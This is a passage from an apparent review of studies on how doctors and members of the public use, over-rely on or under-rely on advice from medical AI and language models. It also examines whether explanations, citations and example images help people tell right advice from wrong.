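Clinicians can also gain almost nothing from having good advice available. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to use their ordinary reference sources with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 were fully qualified and 24 were still in specialist training. They had an hour for up to six written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92% for diagnostic reasoning, but the doctors' median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The doctors with GPT-4 weren't significantly faster either, at 519 seconds per case compared with 565.

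The trial compared groups, so we can't tell from it how often doctors read a correct diagnosis from GPT-4 and dismissed it, though people often cite the result as proof that doctors reject good advice. Some probably did, but others might have asked a narrow question and never received the diagnosis. The scoring may also have favoured the model. Graders gave credit for listing the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and a language model can write a full list in seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may leave out points that seem obvious.

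*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) compares the trial with two later studies. In their second trial, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients, such as which treatment or test should come next. McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 internal medicine physicians difficult published cases and a Google model. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the ten the physician listed. The last column below shows the doctors' gain from using the model, divided by the gap between the doctors alone and the model alone.

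| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis (Goh, 2024)** | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| **Management (Goh, 2025)** | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| **Ten possible diagnoses (McDuff, 2025)** | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

How much doctors benefit from a model's help evidently varies, since the same research group found that doctors gained almost none of the available improvement in one task and nearly all of it in another. The type of task may explain the difference. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis has to abandon it to accept a different one, whereas a doctor with a treatment plan can add the model's suggestions to it without admitting a mistake. Nobody has tested that explanation on these data. The last column is also a limited measure of reliance, because a doctor who copied every answer would close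 100% of the gap but would also repeat the model's mistakes.

Specialists can also fail to benefit from AI advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and did worse than the AI alone either way. The radiologists may have given the AI's predictions too little weight. Or they may have followed the AI often but on the wrong occasions, so that the errors it introduced cancelled out the errors it corrected. Telling radiologists that the AI outperforms them would help only in the first case.

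Most evidence on newer models comes from studies that don't test doctors using them. Of the eight studies in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, only the three above tested doctors and AI together, and the other five compared AI with doctors. In Brodeur and colleagues' 2026 study, for instance, OpenAI's o1 scored 89% on management questions, and doctors scored 34%. On 76 real emergency cases, o1 gave the right or nearly right diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, and doctors did so in 55.3%. There is therefore much more evidence that the models have improved than that using them improves doctors' decisions.

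The effect of a model's suggestions may also depend on whether they arrive during the consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based tool that made suggestions while doctors were still gathering information. An early suggestion can prompt a doctor to ask a question that would otherwise have come too late, but it can also arrive before the doctor has formed an independent opinion to compare it with. The researchers saw a sign of over-reliance.

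### What it can now cost to reject right advice

As models improve, ignoring their advice does more harm. In October 2026, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, from Microsoft AI, presented a study in *Science* that compared generalist doctors with a system called MAI-DxO. The system has language models play a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses, choose questions and tests, and challenge one another. It worked through 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department cases. The scores in the first two rows below come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, and the other two rows are calculated from them.

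| | Journal cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctors right** | 36.1% | 46.8% |
| **System right** | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| **Only the system right** | 47.1% to 63.9% | 33.5% to 53.2% |
| **Only the doctor right** | 0% to 16.8% | 0% to 19.7% |

The ranges are wide because the overall scores don't show how often doctors and the system made mistakes on the same cases. Even so, the system had the right diagnosis when a typical doctor working alone did not in at least a third of the emergency cases. The reverse was true in fewer than a fifth.

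The doctors in this study did not see the system's answers. Berger and colleagues estimated that, in other tasks, people adopted 34% of right advice and resisted 80% of wrong advice. At those rates, the doctors would have diagnosed about 58% to 61% of the emergency cases correctly if they had seen the answers. That is well above the 46.8% they got right alone, but about 20 points below what they would achieve by accepting every answer. A general warning to be sceptical, like the one in the 1,000-case example, would widen that shortfall if the system performed as well on a hospital's own patients.

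The simulation gives several reasons to doubt that it would. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the journal test in detail. A doctor or an AI system began with two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until ready to name a diagnosis. Another language model, the "gatekeeper", held the full case file and revealed each finding only when asked. If the file lacked a test result, the gatekeeper invented a plausible one, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged only eight as potential problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

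The gatekeeper seems to have treated both sides fairly, but it was far easier to question than a patient because it replied in clinical language and did not forget when symptoms began. In the 2026 study, too, an AI agent supplied details from existing records, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026).

Nori and colleagues point out that the journal cases included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test could not measure false positives. The emergency cases were more ordinary, but all the patients were admitted to hospital. Neither set shows how often the system would wrongly diagnose a serious disease in someone without one. A family doctor who accepted all of the system's suggestions might send many such people for unnecessary scans and biopsies.

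The doctors also worked under unusual conditions. They were generalists working alone, whereas in practice specialists or teams would usually review cases as complex as those in the journal, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes. In the 2025 version, 21 doctors who could not use search engines or other sources averaged 20% on 56 cases. The doctors in the 2026 study had reference materials and scored 36.1%. The two sets of cases were different, so the materials may not explain the whole improvement, but consulting a specialist would probably have helped even more. For many of these patients, rejecting the system's advice would have delayed the right diagnosis until they saw a specialist rather than prevented it, though such a delay can be serious.

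Doctors can face this choice without Microsoft's system. According to UA.News, GPT-5 with a short prompt diagnosed 78.9% of the journal cases correctly, and the panel arrangement added only about four percentage points. The panel also cut the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 per case, from $8,400 with GPT-5 alone. In the emergency cases, it did not significantly improve accuracy or cost. A generalist with an ordinary chatbot may therefore have access to advice that is nearly as good, if the doctor thinks to ask for it and supplies the right facts.

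Microsoft plans a more realistic test with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Consenting patients will talk to the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The test should show how well the system performs with real patients, but it can show whether doctors recognise correct advice only if they also see the recommendations.

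### Where conversations between patients and chatbots broke down

Bean and colleagues tested what happens when the person supplying the facts has no medical training. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through an online platform and gave them written scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

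The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to rely on whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

Given the full scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. People with a chatbot chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without one. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, so even someone who followed their advice perfectly would often have made the wrong choice.

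The researchers could see where the right answers got lost because they had the conversations.

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model received the whole scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant named a relevant condition in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

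The first loss, of about 26 percentage points, happened because the models often received too little information or misinterpreted what they received. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left important facts out of their first message, and only seven of them mentioned further symptoms later. A doctor would have asked, because patients don't know which symptoms matter. Some participants asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which kept the models from suggesting other causes. The models also made their own mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

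The second loss was larger, at about 34 points, and happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were barely better at picking out the good suggestions than if they had chosen among them at random. Distrust alone therefore doesn't explain the loss, and encouraging participants to trust the chatbot more would have made them accept its bad suggestions too.

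A few participants found ways to check the model's advice. One withheld a fact and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested. Others steered the conversation away from a mistake. But two people justified their choices by treating the chatbot as if it were human, one explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The study has two main weaknesses as a guide to what patients do now. Participants read about somebody else's symptoms for £2.25, whereas real patients can feel their own pain and have more reason to keep asking, although fear may also make them describe it badly. The data also date from August to October 2024, and companies have since replaced the models tested with much more capable ones. A newer model that asked better questions could reduce the first loss. Giving one clear recommendation instead of a list might reduce the second, but it would make a wrong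 recommendation harder to notice.

Developers can't learn how well people will do with a new model by giving it exam questions or having it talk to a simulated patient. When the researchers tried both, a model in several cases scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while people using it for that scenario scored below 20%. Language models playing the patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. The simulated patients' scores in each scenario were also unrelated to how often people named the right conditions.

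### Tests of health chatbots in 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues soon reported in *Nature Medicine* that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, an article in the newsletter You Can Know Things, said the chatbot had advised staying at home in more than half of the scenarios that required an emergency room. The figure doesn't show this, because advice to see a doctor in a day or two would also count as under-triage.

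The figure may depend heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. They told the chatbot to choose one of four lettered options, to use only the information in the message, and not to ask anything. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five general-purpose models with and without these instructions, presenting the same asthma emergency 25 times in each format. With lettered options, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. The other two, both Claude models, recommended it every time in both formats.

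The effect across all 17 scenarios was much smaller. The models gave the right level of urgency in 63.6% of the exam-style trials and 70.1% of the trials with messages like those a patient might type. With the original study's prompts, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of the asthma case, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in seven. Removing the instructions improved some models' answers and made others worse.

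This is good evidence that 51.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often patients get dangerously mild advice, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The researchers could not test the product because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work. They also used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the models they were testing, to classify the level of urgency each free-text answer recommended. The two models agreed 94.7% of the time, but no clinician checked their classifications.

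Fraile Navarro and colleagues expect real conversations to go better than their single-message tests, because a chatbot can ask follow-up questions and may remember a patient's history. Bean and colleagues' results give some reason to expect the opposite, since their participants could exchange as many messages as they liked and the models still did much worse than when given the whole scenario at once. Newer chatbots may ask better questions, but neither 2026 test involved a person who had to describe the symptoms or decide what to do with the answer.

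### What recurs across tasks

Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate in every kind of task where researchers measured its effect, from written cases to mammograms, ECGs and prescriptions. The drop in accuracy varied too much for a hospital to apply a figure from one task to another. Part of the variation comes from how much of the advice was wrong in each study. Half of the recommendations in Qazi and colleagues' altered set were wrong, compared with 12 of the last 40 in the mammography experiment.

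The model alone also tended to outperform the people using it, whether they were doctors diagnosing written cases, radiologists reading chest X-rays or members of the public. The exception was management decisions, where doctors using GPT-4 did almost as well as the model alone. The tests partly explain this pattern, because in each one someone had already gathered the facts and put them in a form the model could use. The public's trouble with chatbots shows how much can go wrong when nobody has done this.

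Evidence on how clinicians' experience affects their response to advice is more limited. Senior radiologists resisted wrong mammogram ratings better than juniors did, and research on false agreement suggests the same pattern, but this doesn't establish that juniors gain more from right advice. Even very experienced radiologists may need protection from a model's mistakes, so a hospital can't make a system safe just by restricting it to senior staff.

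Members of the same profession can rely too much on AI for one task and too little for another. Radiologists followed bad suggestions about mammograms, but on average gained nothing from AI that read chest X-rays better than they did. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff over-rely or under-rely on AI has to test them on the task in question.

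## Whether explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong

An explanation helps clinicians judge a model's advice only if those who see it accept right advice more often and wrong advice less often than those who see the advice alone. In the terms of Schemmer and colleagues, the adoption rate and the resistance rate should both rise.

If an explanation leads clinicians to follow more of the right advice but reject less of the wrong advice, it has made the advice more persuasive without making them better judges of it. Overall accuracy can still improve, because most of the advice is right. Higher trust alone does not show that clinicians' responses to either kind of advice have changed. A proper test needs clinicians who see the advice without the explanation, and enough wrong advice to measure how often clinicians reject it. Many experiments lack one or the other.

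### The MHRA working group's pilot

After the MHRA's working group had looked at models and explanations for heart-attack risk, Alattal and colleagues showed the same material to eight practising clinicians from outside the group. They chose ten records from a set of 50 synthetic patients. The neural network classified eight of the ten correctly, four as high-risk and four as low-risk. It missed one high-risk patient and wrongly flagged one low-risk patient as high-risk.

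The clinicians had a short briefing on how to read the explanations. For each patient in turn, they made their own diagnosis and named the factors that had influenced it most. They then saw the network's answer, its confidence and the explanations, and could change their minds.

On their own, the clinicians tended to overestimate risk. Their majority view was right for all five high-risk patients but for only one of the five low-risk patients. It differed from the network's answer for six patients. The network was right about four of these, and the majority switched to its answer each time, correcting four false alarms. The network was wrong about the other two, and the majority switched to its answer for one of them. These changes would have raised the majority's total from six right answers to nine, one more than the network got alone.

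All eight clinicians said the explanations made them more confident in their diagnoses, particularly when the reasons matched what they already knew. The regulators saw the adopted error as a sign of automation bias or badly calibrated trust.

Alattal and colleagues conclude that local explanations increased trust and accuracy. The explanations may not have caused the gain in accuracy, because nobody saw the network's answer without one. Clinicians who had overestimated a patient's risk might have changed their minds just as readily if they had seen only "low risk" and a confidence figure. Two wrong outputs are also far too few to measure how well clinicians resist wrong advice.

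In the pilot, three of the eight clinicians made the same mistake as the network, for the same reasons. They had already judged the patient with the false alarm to be at high risk because of age and chronic kidney disease, so the explanation would have confirmed their error. The other five had noticed the patient's clear history and stable blood pressure and cholesterol.

### Earlier experiments on antidepressants and melanoma

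A much larger experiment had already compared advice with and without explanations. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in 17 written scenarios. Five scenarios had no advice, and the other 12 included a recommendation from a simulated model, which was wrong in a third of them.

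Some recommendations had no explanation. Others had a placebo explanation, which said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. A third version listed four details from the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation, and a fourth gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Five experts had rated every drug for every patient as a poor, fair or best choice, worth 0, 0.5 or 1. Without advice, the clinicians averaged 0.357.

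| What came with the recommendation | Average score, right recommendation | Average score, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| **Placebo** | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| **Details from the patient's history** | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| **Prescribing rules of thumb** | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Right advice barely helped, whatever explanation came with it. Wrong advice accompanied by details from the patient's history led to significantly worse choices than no advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites this result as a sign that specific explanations make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. But testing that claim requires comparing wrong advice that included those details with wrong advice that had no explanation, and Jacobs and colleagues report no significant difference between the two (0.262 against 0.298). After wrong advice, clinicians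 chose slightly better with the rules of thumb or the placebo than with no explanation, but not significantly so. The experiment doesn't support the idea that explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice, but it doesn't establish that they do harm either.

McCradden (2021), in *When is accuracy off-target?*, suggests why patient details might make wrong advice more convincing, if they do. Doctors combine medical evidence with facts about the individual, and a model that lists such facts may seem to do the same when it is only predicting something narrow, such as who will stop taking the drug. McCradden also finds it encouraging that clinicians who knew the most about machine learning relied on the advice less, yet rated it more useful. They chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about the subject. But clinicians who knew more also tended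 to make worse choices and be more confident in them.

Many other studies have measured trust. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed the ten they could find by March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two, depending on the explanation. The evidence is weaker than this count suggests, because all ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. One of the five positive studies surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan about whether they would use AI they found explainable, and another study had two participants. Even good studies of trust would not show whether clinicians placed the extra trust in correct outputs.

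*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested explanations that closely matched the ones clinicians give. Compared with conventional AI, they significantly increased clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses, but not their accuracy. In a later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. This is some of the best evidence in favour of explanations, and it comes from specialists who were given reasons in terms they use themselves. But the result is for accuracy across all the images, so the dermatologists may have improved by accepting more right advice without becoming better at rejecting wrong advice.

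Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, included wrong advice but could hardly measure its effect. They showed 23 health professionals ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19. For the first five, a tool recommended hospital admission or discharge and showed a risk score. For the other five, it also showed a SHAP chart and a plot of how earlier patients had fared. The explanations did not significantly change trust, satisfaction or understanding. Wysocki and colleagues report less automation bias among the benefits and more over-reliance among the harms. But each half had only one wrong recommendation, and each was for a different patient, so they could not separate the effect of the explanation from the difficulty of the case.

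### Language-model explanations for the public and for doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent comparison, covering four ways of presenting the same kind of advice. The researchers first asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An AI model was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some people saw nothing else, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's output.

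| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction and confidence only** | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| **With a heat map** | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| **With similar images** | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| **With a written explanation** | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every display that increased the benefit of right advice also increased the harm from wrong advice. The written explanation increased both the most, and its extra harm compared with showing the prediction alone was statistically significant. People also tended to accept a right answer even when its written explanation was poor.

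Even so, people who read the written explanations improved the most overall, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for those who saw the prediction alone. The explanations added 4.8 points to the gain from right advice and 6.5 points to the loss from wrong advice. On these figures, they lead to more right answers than the prediction alone whenever the model is right more than about 58% of the time, and this model was right 83% of the time. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose the written explanations over the other three displays, even though people who read them lost the most accuracy when the model was wrong. The choice could also change if missing a melanoma does much more harm than needless worry about a mole.

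Xu and colleagues then gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's output raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was largest with the bare prediction and smallest with the written explanation, at 17.7 points. In MIT's account of the published study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, however, the difference between the bare prediction and the written explanation was not statistically significant.

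Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them, which may be partly true, but the physicians also had few correct answers for wrong advice to spoil. Each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. If they were as accurate on those photographs as on the rest, wrong advice could have spoiled a correct answer only about 44 times in the whole study, spread over four displays. The accuracy score also would not change if a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis.

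The same problem affects the comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and appeared more deferential. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they gave no right answers when the AI was wrong. This would include someone who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis but chose another wrong one, and students would do that more often because they know less dermatology.

The written explanations did improve one thing, the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with an explanation and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when to feel unsure can ask for a second opinion, which would be valuable in a clinic even though the experiment's scoring did not count it.

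### Citations, example images and eye referrals

Some systems cite sources instead of explaining their reasoning. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks up dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. They tested it on 46 physicians, nearly all fully qualified. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

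| | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one source seemed to support the answer** | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| **No source seemed to support it** | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Looking for a source that supported the system's answer was a sensible strategy. The system was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But a source can match the answer exactly and still not apply to the patient. When physicians thought a source supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

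This study was not a randomised comparison of answers with and without citations. Chanda and colleagues told physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but physicians who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more favourably. The figures are therefore good evidence that physicians accepted answers more often when the sources seemed to support them, but weaker evidence that citations caused physicians to follow wrong advice.

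In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a third kind of explanation, which uses examples from the training data. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, used ultrasound images to estimate how far along a pregnancy was, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the scan to parts of earlier scans, so a foetus was in effect judged to be 30 weeks old because it looked like another 30-week foetus.

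When Nicolson and colleagues had clinicians judge the age of a foetus by eye, seeing a model's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding an explanation reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this further change was not significant. Appropriate reliance, defined as relying on the model only when it was closer to the truth, rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was also not significant. The clinicians' confidence increased, while their trust, if anything, fell. The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied it. They had no training in judging age by eye, however, and in ordinary practice they measure the foetus.

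Individual results varied widely around these averages. One sonographer's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after seeing the explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some became more accurate and others less accurate. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but neither age, experience nor earlier opinions about AI predicted who would improve. With ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect of experience, but a hospital can't assume that an explanation will affect all its staff the same way.

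The clearest evidence that explanations can harm health professionals' decisions comes from glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, studied how primary eye care providers decide which patients need an urgent referral. Post-hoc explanations made the providers follow wrong recommendations more often, and providers working with the AI did worse than the AI alone, which was 80% accurate. An earlier preprint on the same problem had a more favourable title, *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024).

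### Why explanations can have opposite effects

An explanation can help a doctor recognise wrong advice by exposing a fault in the model's reasoning. A doctor who reads that a model recommended fluids because blood pressure was low may remember that the patient is on dialysis. But the doctor has to notice the fault and believe that it is one. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes a 2025 study of paediatric care by McCradden and colleagues in which many participants did not notice when two explanations prioritised opposite features. Some who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

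That response suggests that people can treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. If so, a more detailed display will lead people to accept more of both right and wrong advice. This happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where participants with the richest display followed 77.4% of right advice, compared with 67.8% for the plainest, but overrode only 35.4% of wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. In the antidepressant experiment, however, a placebo explanation with no content did not make clinicians significantly more likely to go along with wrong advice. The content or fluency of an explanation may therefore matter more than its presence.

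Explanations also take effort to read. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Naiseh and colleagues in which doctors and pharmacists skipped explanations they found slow, complicated or redundant, or used them only to confirm what they already thought. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024), Simkute likewise concludes from earlier research that experts often find explanations frustrating and do not engage with them.

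A sepsis experiment suggests that extra information can lead physicians to think less about the patient. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat up to six difficult written cases. The physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. The researchers intended the lists to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning.

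Physicians given a single recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those given options to consider and 42.9% for those given options to avoid. Only the difference between the single-recommendation and options-to-avoid groups was significant. Physicians without AI chose one of the best treatments 47.1% of the time, and none of the groups with AI differed significantly from them. The single recommendation was often poor, and always following it would have led to one of the best treatments 31.8% of the time. Many physicians chose a treatment that was close to the poor recommendation but better. One wrote that the AI had made them think longer because it felt like someone was watching. The experiment compared formats of advice and did not compare explained with unexplained advice, but it shows that doctors can improve on bad advice without an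 explanation, and that giving them more to read may not help.

### When checking an explanation is worth the effort

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that researchers including Vasconcelos and colleagues have looked to explanations as a remedy for over-reliance. Whether explanations help may depend on how much effort it takes to check them compared with doing the task. Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to work through a patient's records. If an explanation points to one blood result that the doctor can confirm in 20 seconds, checking it is an easy way to catch a mistake. If checking takes six minutes, the doctor would do better to ignore the explanation and work through the records, but a busy doctor will probably accept the advice without doing either.

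This account fits much of the evidence. A heat map over a mole shows which area influenced the model's output, but the reader has to diagnose the mole to find out whether that area is suspicious. A written explanation that mentions an irregular border seems easier to check, but the reader has to know how irregular a border must be before it matters. For a member of the public, that knowledge is most of what the diagnosis requires, so the explanation is easy to believe but hard to check.

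Citations are easier to check, which may be why physicians could use them to tell good answers from bad with some success. Physicians made mistakes when the easy check, whether the source agreed with the answer, gave a different result from the harder one, whether the answer was right for the patient. Explanations can give clinicians unwarranted confidence when they make it easy to check something other than whether the advice is right.

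The trials above don't test this account directly, because none of them measured and varied the difference between the time clinicians needed to check an explanation and the time they needed to do the task unaided. In the ultrasound study, the time per image rose from 17.2 seconds to 19.6 with explanations, which was not a significant increase. Either the clinicians could check the explanations very quickly or they weren't checking them closely. The account also assumes that people weigh effort sensibly, but someone who is sure the model is right has no reason to make even a 20-second check.

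### Differences between explanations and between users

Examples and counterfactuals seem easier to understand than other explanations, but this hasn't made people better at spotting errors. In a second study by Naiseh and colleagues, described by Rosenbacke and colleagues, 41 doctors and pharmacists considered chemotherapy prescriptions with four types of explanation. The participants found examples and counterfactuals clearer than local and global explanations. With explanations of any type, they were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but no better at identifying the wrong ones.

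The evidence on heat maps is mixed. They made little difference to the public's judgements of moles, but the chest X-ray experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite found that saliency maps made radiologists more accurate. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. Its evidence includes a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues of AI in diagnosing hospital patients.

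Explanations may help doctors with moderate expertise more than they help specialists or patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise a 2023 experiment in which Gaube and colleagues showed X-rays to 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists. Explanations in the form of marks on the image improved the first group's accuracy but not the radiologists'. A doctor who reads X-rays only moderately well may need to be shown where to look, but know enough to judge what is there. A radiologist would probably have looked there anyway, and a patient couldn't interpret what was marked.

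On this view, explanations should most help users with intermediate expertise, who know enough to check them but still need them. The melanoma study doesn't fit this pattern, since the dermatologists' gains from explanations were unrelated to their experience. However, they were all specialists, so the range of expertise was narrow.

Even experienced clinicians may be more vulnerable if they see the explanation before they have thought about the case. When Xu and colleagues showed physicians the AI's output first, the share classed as deferential rose most among those given written explanations, by 19 percentage points. With 153 physicians divided among eight conditions, that increase is about four people, so it is better grounds for another trial than for changing practice.

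*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, reports that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI and whether the advice was correct had more consistent effects than explanations or expertise did. A hospital would therefore probably gain more from a model that makes fewer mistakes than from better explanations of the model it already has.

### How the workshops' expectations have held up

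The experiments support the developers at the PHG roundtable who said that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient. Physicians benefited greatly from predictions of skin disease that came without explanations, and advice that came with explanations still misled people. Clinicians' complaint that LIME charts would take too long to read also seems justified, because professionals in other studies often skipped explanations.

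The AI Airlock participants expected local explanations to help clinicians judge whether a suggestion fits medical practice. Clinicians do seem to use them this way, since those in the MHRA pilot gained confidence particularly when the reasons matched what they knew. But the explanations did not stop them from adopting one of the network's two wrong answers. Clinicians also favoured explanations of outputs that contradict their own judgment, but the experiments do not show that these would protect them. If the model contradicts a clinician because it is mistaken, a persuasive reason makes it harder for the clinician to keep the right answer.

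It remains uncertain whether junior doctors should be taught with local explanations, as recommended. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, a senior nurse said junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Wysocki and colleagues also report that explanations helped less experienced staff learn about an unfamiliar subject. But the public's response to written explanations of moles shows the risk of giving explanations to readers who lack the knowledge to challenge them. Until someone tests whether juniors learn the right lessons, a supervisor should go through the explanations with them and include cases where the model was wrong.

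Researchers have tested explanations much more than ways of telling clinicians when a model is unreliable, though clinicians want both. Of the 23 professionals in Wysocki and colleagues' study, 20 wanted to see the factors behind a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. A confidence figure meets the second need only if it is lower when the model is wrong, and the MHRA group's neural network assigned 97% confidence to its false alarm. The regulators' preferred alternative was documentation naming the patients for whom a model does badly. None of these experiments compared such a warning with an explanation, although a doctor can usually tell at once whether the warning applies to a patient.

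## Checking a model's predictions in drug discovery

Chemists can test a prediction in the laboratory before it affects a patient, but making molecules takes time, so they have to choose which predictions to test. A badly chosen experiment may not reveal the model's mistake.

### From a score to an experiment

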